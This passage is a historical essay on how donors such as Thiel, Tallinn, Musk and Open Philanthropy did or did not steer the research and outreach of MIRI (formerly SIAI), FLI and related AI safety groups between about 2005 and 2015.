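Karnofsky was equally critical of the organization. He saw few impressive endorsements and few ways for SIAI to find out if it was wrong. Its staff seemed to spend most of their time on things other than AI, such as LessWrong posts and rationality training. When he interviewed staff in February 2011, the first activity they described was a plan by SIAI's president, Michael Vassar, to have a panel of experts make sense of the research on subjects such as diet.

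Karnofsky also suggested that people who cared about existential risk put their money in a donor-advised fund, an account that holds charitable gifts until the donor chooses a recipient. He argued that withholding money from SIAI would help its mission more than donating, "through incentive effects alone". He was openly trying to change the institute through its income, although his own organization had never funded it.

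Within a year, by April 2013, the institute had renamed itself MIRI, sold its annual conference, the Singularity Summit, and moved its rationality training into a separate charity, the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR). Luke Muehlhauser, its executive director, wrote that MIRI had once done three things and now did only research. It would spend less effort on outreach and concentrate on the mathematics of Friendly AI. These changes largely answered Karnofsky's complaint about scattered activities. Muehlhauser had read a draft of the critique and had accepted much of its criticism of the institute's past competence.

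The dates suggest Karnofsky had less influence than this implies. SIAI published the new name of its rationality group three days before his post, and he mentioned the planned split himself. MIRI's *2013 in Review* dates the decision to cut outreach to mid-2012 and ties it to an offer from Singularity University, a Silicon Valley education company, to buy the Summit. That is close enough to the critique that Karnofsky could have influenced the decision. Muehlhauser (2013), in *Greetings from The Executive Director*, told supporters that the move had been the goal "for roughly a decade". He had an obvious reason to present it as a plan rather than a retreat, but the institute's first mission statement was also only about Friendly AI.

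In its choice of research, MIRI did the opposite of what Karnofsky advised. He had predicted that theories of Friendliness would probably prove irrelevant, and within a year MIRI devoted almost its whole programme to them. If MIRI had been trying to win GiveWell's recommendation, it would have made more sense to write about tool AI.

In an exchange with Karnofsky that GiveWell (2011) published, Tallinn, who was already a donor, wrote that he valued the Summit as a place to discuss and spread the institute's ideas. He hoped its research would produce tools that made AGI development safer, such as "tripwires", mechanisms that would escape an AGI's notice and shut it down if it behaved unexpectedly. Two years later MIRI had sold the Summit and was working on logic. Its later research on corrigibility did concern AI that accepts being shut down, but that is a different idea from a hidden shutdown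 mechanism. The donor-control view has difficulty explaining this case, because Tallinn stated his wishes before the change and kept giving even though MIRI didn't follow them.

MIRI gave its own reasons for the move. FHI and CSER had begun doing outreach with the prestige of Oxford and Cambridge, few people were qualified to do good research on AI strategy, and mathematicians could work on a clearly stated problem without sharing MIRI's opinions about AI. When MIRI posted an early result from its first workshop, the Fields medalist Timothy Gowers commented within hours. Karnofsky had found this kind of outside attention lacking, and his critique may have contributed no more to the choice of subject than a desire for more of it.

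Money did influence the research in a simpler way, through what MIRI could afford. The institute said it was somewhat short of funds for hiring researchers and thought it might hire nobody that year. A small workshop cost only about $5,000, and MIRI planned to have four to eight people at each. It also argued that cheap experiments were a better way to learn what worked, so it might have started with workshops even with more money.

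The Friendly AI part of MIRI's *2013 in Review* estimates that MIRI published roughly as much of this research that year as in all previous years together. According to notes published by Open Philanthropy (2013), Yudkowsky told Karnofsky in October 2013 that the strategy was to gather people who could map the theoretical problems, then find enough money to pay them. This order, with the money following the plan, fits the ideas-first view, but a fundraiser who had already tailored the plan to donors would have been unlikely to tell one.

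### Thiel's account, and his departure

Thiel himself described the institute's change of direction in a January 2023 talk on technological stagnation at the Oxford Union. A blogger transcribed part of it in *Peter Thiel's second thoughts about funding Eliezer Yudkowsky and friends* (2023). Thiel recalled that the Singularity Institute had been optimistic about AI, wanted faster progress and thought a little care would be enough. When he got back in touch with people there, by 2015, they no longer seemed to be pushing AI as hard. He said the institute had turned into "some kind of escapist Burning Man camp" and that its outlook had gone from transhumanist to Luddite. He thought Yudkowsky had confirmed his suspicion in an April 2022 post, writing that humanity was not going to solve the alignment problem and should aim to die with slightly more dignity.

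Thiel is right that the institute stopped trying to build AI. It had employed Goertzel to work on AGI, and by 2015 it was doing mathematics. He is less reliable about when the institute began to fear AI. In 2005, the year his first challenge opened, SIAI was giving talks on AI and existential risk at Stanford and elsewhere, and Yudkowsky was writing chapters for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a book that Bostrom co-edited. The institute already believed that AI would be dangerous by default. Over the next decade, it gave up its plan to be the first to build AI and to make it safe.

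Thiel's account was also a recollection of events eight or more years old, and it served the argument of his talk. Karnofsky's critique is better evidence on whether Thiel agreed with SIAI, because he wrote it in 2012, while Thiel was still giving. After watching Thiel speak at the Summits, Karnofsky thought the two disagreed. Thiel seemed to favour faster innovation in general, whereas SIAI expected AGI to be catastrophic unless somebody solved Friendliness first. Karnofsky guessed that Thiel might be paying for the Summit, or for more interest in ambitious technology. Thiel and SIAI therefore probably disagreed for years without either changing position. Thiel's money helped keep the Summit going, which is a kind of influence, but it did not bring SIAI's research into line with his opinions.

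Thiel's later remarks show the same dislike of caution about AI but add little about MIRI. On Joe Rogan's podcast in August 2024, in a passage reproduced in *Thiel on AI & Racing with China* (2024), he said he liked neither effective altruists nor luddites but thought they were winning the arguments. He also said that global control of computing power, an idea he attributed to the policy research organization RAND, sounded even worse than the AI dangers it was meant to prevent. By July 2026 he was giving talks and writing about the Antichrist, and Fortune (2026) reported that his category of "legionnaires" included AI safety researchers such as Yudkowsky.

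MIRI's work hardly changed after the Thiel Foundation's support ended in 2015. Agent Foundations remained its main programme, and its budget rose from $1.65 million in 2015 to about $2 million in 2016. If donors controlled MIRI's research, the work Thiel wanted should have stopped when he left, but by then MIRI had already stopped doing the work he says he wanted.

The ideas-first view fits this case better, since Thiel says he lost sympathy as the institute moved away from building AI. But he may have had other reasons. He was also a founding backer of OpenAI, which began in December 2015 and suited his wish for faster progress. And the foundation had kept giving for two years after the institute turned to mathematics.

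His departure is also a poor test of how much MIRI depended on him, because by 2015 MIRI could lose him and still grow. The foundation's gifts over ten years totaled about as much as MIRI's income in 2015 alone. If he had left in 2010, that would have been a much more serious test.

### Open Philanthropy and the machine-learning agenda

Open Philanthropy, MIRI's next major funder, examined the institute's research far more closely than Thiel had. It wrote that years of informal conversations with MIRI had contributed to its decision to investigate AI risk, which later became one of its main causes. In 2015 it hired Muehlhauser from MIRI as a research analyst.

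In 2016 Open Philanthropy reviewed five results from MIRI's Agent Foundations agenda that MIRI considered among its best recent work. Four technical advisors, including Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, divided up the four written papers, with two advisors reviewing each. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student gave outside opinions. Daniel Dewey, the programme officer for AI risk, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda. The reviewers found most of the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what a bright graduate student might produce without supervision in one to three years.

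The advisors objected more strongly to the subject. They agreed that Agent Foundations was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, the method behind most modern AI, produced transformative systems within 20 years. Some thought versions of the agenda could be valuable if pursued well, and Christiano, who had thought about such questions longest, tended to be the most optimistic. MIRI had predicted that, whether or not it had made real progress, reviewers would probably not be impressed without much more discussion than they had time for. This may have been true, but it's an awkward defence because it would also excuse poor work.

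In August 2016, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 despite its "strong reservations". It had decided against giving $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more researchers. It made the smaller grant because it thought its own assessment might be wrong and because MIRI had worked for years on aligning AI with human values while few others did. It also wanted a wider range of approaches in the field, credited MIRI with describing the problem early and in detail, and wanted to compensate staff for the time the review had taken. It chose the amount partly to signal that it saw substantial value in MIRI but did not fully endorse it. Smaller funders often follow larger ones, so this published judgment could affect MIRI's income by much more than $500,000.

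Just before this grant, MIRI changed its agenda in a way Open Philanthropy was likely to welcome. In May 2016 it announced that part of its staff would work on safe systems descended from existing machine learning. It published the agenda, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, on 27 July and received the grant in August. Open Philanthropy's page lists the new work as one reason to hope that MIRI's research would improve. MIRI had talked to the funder's staff for years and probably knew they wanted safety research to stay close to practical AI. This sequence fits the dependence view's prediction that a group will move towards a donor's preferences before the money arrives.

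MIRI may have had reasons for the new agenda other than a wish to please Open Philanthropy. It had recently hired Jessica Taylor, who had hands-on experience with machine learning and helped lead the new work. Interest in machine learning was also growing widely, and DeepMind's program AlphaGo had beaten one of the world's best Go players that March. MIRI's staff presented the agenda as preparation for a bleak case, in which AGI arrived soon and from systems much like those of the day. They also continued the Agent Foundations work. The timing alone is not enough to choose between these explanations.

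On 4 July 2017 MIRI announced that it would do relatively little work on its machine-learning agenda over the next year. Taylor and Patrick LaVictoire had left, and Andrew Critch had taken leave. MIRI now had little to show from the agenda that Open Philanthropy, its largest institutional funder, preferred. On 7 July Dewey, Open Philanthropy's AI officer, published his own assessment of MIRI's other line of work, explaining why he found different approaches more promising. Open Philanthropy had also warned that renewing its grant in two years would probably require a stronger case for the existing research, impressive results from machine learning, or some other new benefit.

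In October 2017, Open Philanthropy nevertheless renewed its support for three years, at two and a half times the annual rate of its first grant. The funder's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2017) gives two main reasons. Open Philanthropy had by then made more grants in the field, so a larger one to MIRI would look less like an outsized endorsement. A machine-learning researcher with an outstanding reputation had also reviewed MIRI's paper on logical induction very positively.

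Logical induction deals with uncertainty about facts that one could in principle calculate. Ordinary probability theory assumes that a reasoner knows every logical consequence of what it knows, but a real computer has to calculate the trillionth digit of pi, and may have to bet on the answer before it finishes. MIRI's method prices mathematical statements like shares in a market, adjusting the prices so that no trader with reasonable computing power can make unlimited profits while risking a limited sum. A price of 70 cents on a one-dollar share represents a 70% probability, and the prices improve as the system has more time to compute.

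MIRI presented this result to Dewey and Christiano during the 2016 review, before writing it up. The work that won the larger grant was therefore under way before Open Philanthropy had given MIRI anything, and it was part of the agenda Open Philanthropy had doubted. In 2017 Open Philanthropy was still sceptical of the research as a whole, but it now thought there was a real chance the work would prove extremely valuable. It had moved slightly towards MIRI's view of the research, while MIRI had moved away from the work Open Philanthropy preferred.

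This is strong evidence against donor control but weaker evidence against the dependence view, because MIRI did not need Open Philanthropy to survive in 2017. The first grant covered about a quarter of its budget, and MIRI had expected $1.6–2 million from other sources in 2016. The 2017 grant made MIRI more dependent, since Open Philanthropy now aimed to pay for about half of its annual budget.

### Research that donors could not see

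In November 2018 Nate Soares, who had succeeded Muehlhauser as executive director in 2015, announced that MIRI would keep most of its research private by default. The institute had begun new lines of work in 2017 and now told the public little about them. One concern was that its results might help others build dangerous AI sooner. The Haskell programmer Edward Kmett, who had joined that August, continued to publish. He expected people to judge the whole institute by his work because he was the main researcher there who still published openly.

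MIRI's 2018 fundraiser opened four days after it announced its secrecy policy. It raised $951,817 from 348 donors, well under half of what just over 300 donors had given a year earlier. The 2019 fundraiser raised even less, from about 260 donors. MIRI listed secrecy as one reason for the 2019 result, because it made the research harder for donors to evaluate. It also cited lower cryptocurrency prices, a change in American tax law that led people to bunch their gifts into fewer years, and donors who had left well-paid jobs to work on AI risk themselves.

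Secrecy does not seem to have been the main cause of the fall in donations at first. More people gave in 2018 than in 2017, but their gifts were smaller. Vitalik Buterin's 2017 gift accounts for about half of the drop, and the price of ether collapsed during 2018. But the number of donors fell by about a quarter in 2019, and secrecy is a more plausible cause of that.

Over the same period, MIRI's largest funder, Open Philanthropy, increased its support from about $1.3 million a year in its February 2019 grant to about $3.9 million a year in its February 2020 grant. The Committee for Effective Altruism Support, which set these sums, was presumably better placed than a small donor to judge a group that had stopped publishing most of its results. Secrecy may therefore have left MIRI more reliant on a few well-informed funders, although MIRI chose the policy itself and no donor is known to have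 asked for it.

The dependence view can reasonably explain the decision by its timing. MIRI announced the policy 13 months into a three-year grant meant to cover about half its budget, when it could best withstand disapproval from everyone else. On this reading, Open Philanthropy didn't direct MIRI's choice, but its grant made an unpopular choice safer. On the ideas-first view, the staff's belief that publishing could do harm is enough to explain the policy, and both explanations can be true.

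Generous funding did not keep MIRI's private research going. In December 2020, ten months after Open Philanthropy awarded it a two-year grant, the largest in its history, MIRI reported slow progress on the work it had begun in 2017 and said it needed to change course. If MIRI had been choosing its research to please Open Philanthropy, it would have had no reason to announce a failure partway through the grant.

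MIRI's financial position improved again in May 2021, when the anonymous Ethereum investor and Buterin together gave it about $20 million. Its public statements then became much bleaker. Yudkowsky published the post that Thiel quoted in April 2022, and in June a long list of reasons to expect AGI to end in catastrophe. On the dependence view, groups with secure money will say what others avoid. But Open Philanthropy had noticed in 2016, before it gave MIRI anything, that the institute put an unusually high probability on catastrophe and often communicated in undiplomatic ways. Financial security may have made MIRI more outspoken, but it can't explain opinions MIRI already held. By 2022 the institute also had other reasons for pessimism, including its own failed research and rapid progress in AI.

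### New leaders, departing staff and survival

The dates of MIRI's changes in research direction match changes in staff better than changes in donors. SIAI's interest in OpenCog faded after Emerson left and Vassar took over in 2009. The turn to mathematics came under Muehlhauser, who became executive director in November 2011, and the machine-learning agenda came within a year of Soares's appointment. That agenda faltered when the people working on it left. Only the machine-learning agenda followed a new main donor's arrival within a few months, and only if one counts a funder that was still deciding.

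Leaders and donors are overlapping explanations, though, because donors can have a say in who leads. Thiel was one of SIAI's advisors, and Edwin Evans, Tallinn's partner in the 2010 matching challenge, later chaired the board that oversees the executive director. A donor in that position could influence MIRI's research without attaching conditions to a gift. No evidence shows that Evans did, and he may simply have been a supporter willing to serve.

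Donors also chose MIRI partly because of what its staff wrote. Several of its larger donors first came across the institute through *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a novel-length fan fiction that Yudkowsky published online from 2010. Such readers are likely to trust Yudkowsky's judgment and accept whatever research he thinks best. This helps explain why MIRI could ignore so many of its donors' preferences and still keep their support, and it makes the institute's independence seem less remarkable.

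The early gifts affected MIRI's survival more than its choice of research subject. In 2009, thefts cost it more than a fifth of that year's budget, and its executive director left. Thiel's money then kept it going. Muehlhauser arrived as an intern in April 2011 and was running the institute seven months later. The institute held its first mathematics workshop a year after that. Without Thiel's money, SIAI might have found another patron, as it had after the Atkinses could no longer pay. It might also have shrunk to Yudkowsky and a website, leaving no group to turn to mathematics in 2013.

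## What Musk's and Tallinn's money did for university research

MIRI and its staff depended on donors for their income. Most recipients of Musk's $10 million were more secure, because they worked at universities and could also apply to government funders. Under resource dependence theory, a donor should have far less power over a Stanford professor than over a small nonprofit. Musk's programme therefore shows how far donors could change research outside the groups that depended on their gifts.

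### The conference, the letter and the gift

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) held its first conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. Tallinn alone paid for it, according to FLI's *2015 Annual Report* (2016). FLI's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists the eleven people who planned the scientific programme, most of them AI researchers from universities, Google, DeepMind and Microsoft. Tallinn and Musk were not among them, but both spoke in a session on the "intelligence explosion" that self-improving AI might set off.

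The 79 participants left the conference with a list of research priorities covering technical, legal and economic questions. The Future of Humanity Institute (2015) credits one of its researchers as an organizer of the conference and author of its technical agenda. FLI published the list with an open letter calling for research on how to make AI robust and beneficial. By 11 January more than 70 people had signed the letter, according to CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015). They included the three founders of DeepMind, the three founders of CSER, and Musk.

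FLI announced Musk's gift four days later. *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (Siegel, 2015) reproduces Musk's statement, in which he said, "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important", and added that he agreed with them.

According to SuperSummary's retelling of *Life 3.0*, a book by FLI's president Max Tegmark, the conference culminated in the announcement of Musk's gift, so he had privately committed himself before the public saw the letter. The researchers he agreed with were presumably the ones he had just spent the weekend with.

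Other people had worked out what the research should be about before Musk paid for it, which fits the ideas-first view. But FLI also went to Puerto Rico hoping to find money. Tegmark called funding for future projects the "ultimate moonshot triumph", and a list of research priorities is useful when asking a wealthy donor for money. On the dependence view, FLI could have written the list with a donor in mind, though nothing in it looks tailored to Musk.

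Tallinn is a better example for the donor-control view, since he paid for the meeting where others settled the agenda. But the program did not favor his own interests. Only one of the four main sessions was about self-improving AI, the idea that had brought him to the subject. The others covered the economy, the prospects for human-level AI, and law and ethics.

### How FLI chose the projects

FLI wrote the call for proposals and began taking applications on 22 January, a week after the public announcement, according to *January 2015 Newsletter* (Galef, 2015). The call, *Grants RFP Overview* (Future of Life Institute, 2015), excluded work meant to make AI more capable. It gave priority to research that would still help if AI became far more capable than it was then. Work on current systems could also qualify if it was a likely first step towards such research.

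FLI wanted to fund research that government agencies and companies probably would not. It expected to spend roughly half the money on computer science, 20% on policy, 15% on law, ethics and economics, and 15% on education, but said it would adjust these shares depending on the quality of the applications.

About 300 applicants asked the Future of Life Institute (FLI) for some $105 million. FLI invited roughly the strongest quarter to submit full proposals, as its *AI grant results* (2015) reported that March. Sixteen reviewers took part, and a panel of scientists ranked the finalists. On 1 July, FLI named 37 winners, about one applicant in eight. FLI advised a fund at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which formally made the grants.

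Neither FLI's call nor Open Philanthropy's account of the process describes Musk as having any part in choosing projects, but he did set financial terms. FLI could spend only $6 million of his gift in this round, and had to spend it at $2 million a year for three years. This made it almost impossible to use the whole sum if any project was shorter than three years. A one-year project costing $100,000, for example, would use $100,000 of the first year's limit and leave the same amount unspent in each of the next two.

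Open Philanthropy supplied about a sixth of the available money but was far more involved in the selection. Its advisor Dario Amodei joined the review panel and argued for 11 proposals in the first round. Ten advanced to the second round, and four of those won grants. Open Philanthropy thought those four would probably not have advanced without him. Its programme officer, Howie Lempel, reworked the budgets of about ten projects to fit Musk's three-year rule. Its staff also attended the meeting where the panel made its final decisions.

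Open Philanthropy had hoped that FLI would involve a potential funder more than FLI otherwise had reason to. Although it was the smaller donor, it had more influence on the choice of research than the larger one because it had staff who could read proposals and was willing to use them. This partly supports the donor-control view, although four of 37 projects is a modest amount of control.

In the same account, Open Philanthropy gives one of the few descriptions by a funder of how a grantee's dependence affects what it tells the funder. FLI was helping Open Philanthropy judge the proposals, which gave it reason to point out weak ones, but it was also asking Open Philanthropy for money, which gave it reason to make them look good. FLI shared every proposal and the panel's written reports, but Open Philanthropy felt that FLI had not always drawn attention to problems. After the first round,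 FLI's estimate of the number of high-quality proposals led Open Philanthropy to expect significantly more very strong ones than it found. FLI's staff reviewed the account before Open Philanthropy published it, which makes the criticism more credible.

### What the money paid for

FLI's annual report lists every grant. The grants add up to $6,704,830, a little less than the report's stated total of $7.1 million. The table sorts them by subject.

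| Kind of project | Number | Sum | Share | Largest grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning, verification and other work on reliable software | 12 | $2,056,794 | 31% | Percy Liang, Stanford, $255,160 |
| Human values, ethics and oversight in AI systems | 9 | $1,463,339 | 22% | Stuart Russell, Berkeley, $342,727 |
| Mathematics of the kind MIRI did | 2 | $286,750 | 4% | Benja Fallenstein, MIRI, $250,000 |
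| Law, policy and economics | 5 | $655,210 | 10% | Michael Wellman, Michigan, $200,000 |
| Strategy and forecasting | 5 | $1,793,930 | 27% | Nick Bostrom, Oxford, $1,500,000 |
| Conferences and education | 4 | $448,807 | 7% | Wendell Wallach, Yale, $180,000 |

Some projects could go in more than one row, and Open Philanthropy counted only six on policy and strategy, while this table counts ten. The mix is still close to what FLI had expected, except that education received about half its planned share.

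Much of the technical work aimed to make AI systems recognize their own limits. Liang's team planned to build machine-learning systems that detect when conditions no longer match their training and fall back on something safer. Thomas Dietterich of Oregon State University proposed similar work on what he called "unknown unknowns", events the designers had not anticipated. Self-driving cars need this ability as much as a superintelligence does, so the projects would have made sense even to someone who rejected all of Yudkowsky's views.

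The projects on values were closer to MIRI's concerns but used different methods. The Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* describes one by Owain Evans at Oxford on inferring people's preferences from their choices. Existing algorithms assumed that people choose the best available action, so they would infer that a procrastinator prefers not to finish. Evans wanted algorithms that allowed for such mistakes. Paul Christiano, then at Berkeley, received $50,000 to study systems that do what a human operator would have told them to do if the operator had been involved.

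MIRI's own project used toy models, which are deliberately simplified versions of a problem. Fallenstein wanted better models of corrigible AI. Ramana Kumar at Cambridge received $36,750 to write software for agents that reason about changing themselves, using partial solutions to the problem that Löb's theorem creates. Together these two projects received less than Russell's. The panel also gave $196,650 to IDSIA, a Swiss AI laboratory whose researchers criticized this line of work in their proposal. They argued that mathematical proofs about self-improving machines rest on unrealistic assumptions, and proposed letting a machine make small, reversible changes to itself and keep those that experience supported.

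The Future of Life Institute's panel funded research on both sides of the debate over AI risk, which a donor trying to promote a single theory would not have done. Open Philanthropy liked the variety because nobody knew which research would turn out to matter.

Yet the panel largely missed deep learning, which came to dominate AI. Only one of the 37 project titles mentions deep networks, and that project, at Georgia Tech, was about predicting when such a network will be wrong. Open Philanthropy thought that some strong proposals from leading institutions had dropped out between rounds, perhaps because the grants were small. Finalists had heard that requests under $100,000 were more likely to succeed, yet full proposals could run to 15 pages. If so, the size of the budget changed the research more than any donor's opinions did.

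Much of Musk's money went to people Tallinn's money had already brought together. Thirteen of the 37 winners had attended the Puerto Rico conference, and their projects received about half the money, though nearly half of that went to Bostrom's centre. The two largest project grants went to Russell and to Francesca Rossi of the University of Padua, who both sat on FLI's scientific advisory board and had helped plan the conference. They were also among the best-known AI researchers, and Rossi was president of the main international AI conference. Open Philanthropy nevertheless thought the panel had judged on quality and had not favoured either mainstream academics or people already in AI safety.

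### Whether the grants changed anyone's research

Eighteen months into the projects, Open Philanthropy assessed which of them would have happened without the programme. Its conclusions were tentative because it had not studied each project in depth. It thought nine were promising and probably would not have happened otherwise, and four others were particularly likely to help the field grow. Eight grants had gone to people or organizations in the effective altruism movement who were somewhat likely to have done similar work anyway. It suspected the same of at least some of the policy and strategy projects.

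It had also become more worried about relabelling, in which researchers describe their existing work as AI safety. This is a shallow form of dependence, since applicants were saying what they thought the funder liked without changing their research. A small grant may never change more than the application. Many of the three-year projects cost about $60,000 a year, less than Open Philanthropy expected one graduate student to cost.

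Small sums achieved more outside the universities. Grace (2015) reported in *New funding for AI Impacts* that $49,310 from FLI and $8,700 from FHI would pay for a part-time researcher until September 2016 and a little else. Without that money, AI Impacts, a project that tries to forecast when and how advanced AI will arrive, would not have had a researcher.

The biggest grant, $1.5 million for Bostrom's centre, was large for the field. FHI's annual budget was about $1 million at the time, according to GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015). FHI shared the grant with CSER. Bostrom did not have to change direction to get it, because FLI had asked for centres on AI policy and forecasting, which was already close to his subject. Grants like this expand existing programmes, as the ideas-first view predicts.

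### Tallinn, Cambridge and university rules

CSER was already a university centre when Musk's money arrived. Tallinn had co-founded it at Cambridge in 2012 with the philosopher Huw Price and the astronomer Martin Rees, and had provided seed money. He gave up a good deal of control by choosing a university over another nonprofit like SIAI, because a university normally employs the staff, appoints them through its own committees and lets them publish what they find. He could help choose the subject as a co-founder, but this arrangement made it hard for him to determine the conclusions.

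University rules don't fully remove a donor's influence. A centre that relies on short grants still needs someone willing to pay for its next researcher, so the dependence view applies to it. It applies less strongly than to SIAI in 2010, because an academic centre can also apply to research councils and charitable trusts that would be unlikely to fund Yudkowsky.

Tallinn also gained academic standing from the arrangement. CRASSH, a Cambridge research centre for the humanities, reported in *The future of artificial intelligence* that "CSER's Jaan Tallinn" had funded the Puerto Rico conference. This wording presented the Skype millionaire as a member of a Cambridge institute, which must have made it easier to invite sceptical professors to discuss superintelligence.

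University procedures also complicated Musk's grants. FLI capped overheads at 15% of a grant, the share a university keeps for its general costs, and some applicants did not know whether they were supposed to negotiate this with their employers. Because of how FLI received its money, it issued three-year awards as a series of one-year grants, which made it harder for recipients to plan hires and get their universities to approve them.

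### After the grants ended

The projects were to run for up to three years from September 2015. In *$11M AI safety research program launched*, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) said it would spend the remaining $4 million of Musk's gift on whichever areas proved most promising. Open Philanthropy says it later gave FLI $100,000, mainly to run a new call for technical research. That call was narrower than the 2015 one, so the lawyers and economists among the first winners presumably had to seek funding elsewhere.

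By the time of Open Philanthropy's review, FLI had counted 43 peer-reviewed papers from the grants, and some lines of work had also found other funders. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) added wording similar to FLI's to one of its calls for proposals after Russell argued for it. An NSF programme director had contacted him partly because of the open letter. DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, started a programme on AI systems that can explain their decisions, the subject of another 2015 project. Open Philanthropy thought the two might be connected but had no direct evidence.

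If the letter influenced the National Science Foundation more than the grants did, Tallinn's conference deserves more of the credit than Musk's money, because the researchers had to meet before the signatures could be collected, at almost no cost.

Other lines of research continued because people took them to new jobs. Christiano and Amodei went to OpenAI, for example. *Why Elon Musk is donating millions to make artificial intelligence safer* (Vanian, 2015) describes Daniel Dewey as the FLI programme officer overseeing the grants. He moved to Open Philanthropy, where he was soon judging MIRI's research. The Center for Applied Rationality and a summer programme it ran, both winners in 2015, later received grants directly from Open Philanthropy. Much of the work that survived from Musk's programme therefore came to depend on a different donor.

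The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which housed the largest grant, kept operating after the money ran out. A university can protect researchers from their donors, but a dispute with FHI's own university, Oxford, eventually led to the institute's closure.

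## Conferences, open letters and famous names in public outreach

Many people outside universities heard that Musk was funding research, though few read the research his grants paid for. A donor can shape a group's outreach by choosing its message. A famous donor can also affect how the public receives the message without changing it, because reporters write about the donor. Thiel and Musk both became part of the public image of the groups they funded, and the record is often detailed enough to judge which kind of influence they had.

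### Who started the Singularity Summit

SIAI's first large attempt to reach the public was the Singularity Summit, which ran every year from 2006 to 2012. Accounts of its origin differ. In *The Singularity Summit 2007*, Emerson (2007) told reporters that he had created it as SIAI's executive director because only a small group of scientists understood what was at stake. MIRI's *Singularity Summit* page credits MIRI, Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose book *The Singularity Is Near* had popularized the idea. In 2006, when a blogger called SIAI the main force behind the first Summit, Emerson wrote in to stress that it was a Stanford event.

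Thiel was involved in the Singularity Summits from the beginning. *Singularity Summit at Stanford*, a press release circulated by Yudkowsky (2006), lists Thiel's hedge fund, Clarium Capital, among six co-sponsors, and Thiel and Emerson as moderators. Thiel spoke or moderated at four of the seven Summits. His talks were mostly about economics. At the 2009 Summit, he argued that the financial crisis was really a technology crisis, because lenders had bet on future growth that did not come.

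The conference programmes show little sign that Thiel chose the message. Yudkowsky spoke about Friendly AI or the risks of AI in most years. SIAI also invited sceptics, including the environmental writer Bill McKibben in 2006 and the science journalist John Horgan, who debated Kurzweil in 2008. The strongest evidence for Thiel's influence comes from 2011, when the economist Tyler Cowen gave a talk on the "great stagnation", the idea that technological progress has slowed, and then debated it with SIAI's president, Michael Vassar. Thiel cared strongly about this subject, and it had little to do with Friendly AI. But Cowen had published a widely read book on it that year, which was reason enough to invite him.

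### The transhumanist image

Press coverage did not focus mainly on AI safety. *Machine Intelligence* (Myers, 2009) covered the 2009 Summit for Forbes, which linked the article to a set of pictures headed "The Transhumanists Arrive". Transhumanists want to use technology to overcome the limits of the human body, including ageing. The article describes Kurzweil's hopes for brain implants, robotic cars and anti-ageing research, and mentions Thiel as a donor of more than $100,000. The closest it comes to SIAI's own warning is Vassar's remark that people would be as powerless after the Singularity as jellyfish are today.

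Myers also reported that many computer scientists were sceptical. She quoted Ariel Rabkin, a doctoral student at Berkeley who had not attended, as saying that nobody he worked with ever mentioned the Singularity. One student's comment is weak evidence of what the profession thought, and Peter Norvig, Google's director of research, spoke at two Summits. But the comment is consistent with Karnofsky's 2012 complaint that SIAI had few impressive endorsements.

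SIAI created this image itself through the associates it chose, as the ideas-first view would predict, and Thiel's money helped show it to more people. According to Timelines, SIAI sponsored TransVision, the annual meeting of the World Transhumanist Association, in 2004 and 2005, before Thiel's first matching challenge. The Stanford Transhumanist Association co-sponsored the first Summit, and Kurzweil appeared at all seven.

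His fame did affect how people described the institute. Xconomy's 2010 notice *The Singularity Summit* credited Kurzweil and Thiel with founding the Singularity Institute in 2006, instead of its real founders, Yudkowsky and the Atkinses.

### What the Summits brought in

Thiel's name helped SIAI with other wealthy people. Fight Aging!'s *The Singularity Summit at Stanford, May 13th* (2006), by a blogger who followed SIAI closely, says it would be hard to exaggerate the cachet that Thiel's patronage brought "in monied circles", because many people thought he had an excellent sense of where technology was going. By this account, Thiel's endorsement may have been worth more to SIAI than his first $100,000.

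The Summit also became more of an event for people with money. The first was free, and in 2007 a ticket cost $50, a price Emerson said was kept low to attract a large audience. By 2009 the price was $498, and more than 800 people still came. Myers met two London hedge fund managers who had flown in because they thought the Singularity mattered to long-term investors, and she described the speakers as trying to persuade venture capitalists "to open their wallets".

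A writer for The New Atlantis watched Thiel, Yudkowsky and the anti-ageing researcher Aubrey de Grey share a panel that year, and found Yudkowsky condescending and Thiel by far the most charming. De Grey recommended embarrassing people who defended ageing. Thiel disagreed, saying that people often have deep reasons for their beliefs and that he preferred to explain himself carefully. The writer did not admire the movement, so this praise of Thiel carries more weight than a supporter's would, and it suggests that SIAI's main donor may also have been its best public speaker.

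Donors and founders also met one another at the Summits. Hassabis and Legg, whom Yudkowsky introduced to Thiel, both spoke in 2010, the year they started DeepMind. Tallinn gave talks in 2011 and 2012, and the physicist Max Tegmark gave one in 2011 on the future of life from a cosmic perspective. In 2014 Tallinn and Tegmark were among the founders of FLI. The Summits probably helped to bring FLI about, because SIAI had gathered the few people likely to start such a group and there were few other places to meet them, though appearing on the same programme does not show that the two men began working together there.

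On 6 December 2012 Singularity University announced that it had bought the Summit. Joshua Fox, a commentator quoted by Timelines, welcomed the sale because he thought the event had always been off-topic for SIAI. Singularity University did not continue it in its original form. EA Global, the effective altruism conference, took on some of the Summit's character. Amy Willey Labenz, who had produced the last three Summits, later organized EA Global in some years.

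Thiel's foundation kept giving to the institute until 2015. If he was giving for the sake of the Summit, as Karnofsky had guessed, his support should have ended fairly soon after the sale.

### Musk's warnings of 2014 and 2015

Musk began warning the public about AI before he donated to FLI. In August 2014 he recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* on Twitter and wrote that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. That October he said at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that people developing AI were "summoning the demon". He took the concern from the field's most prominent book but chose his own wording, and newspapers used the demon phrase in their headlines.

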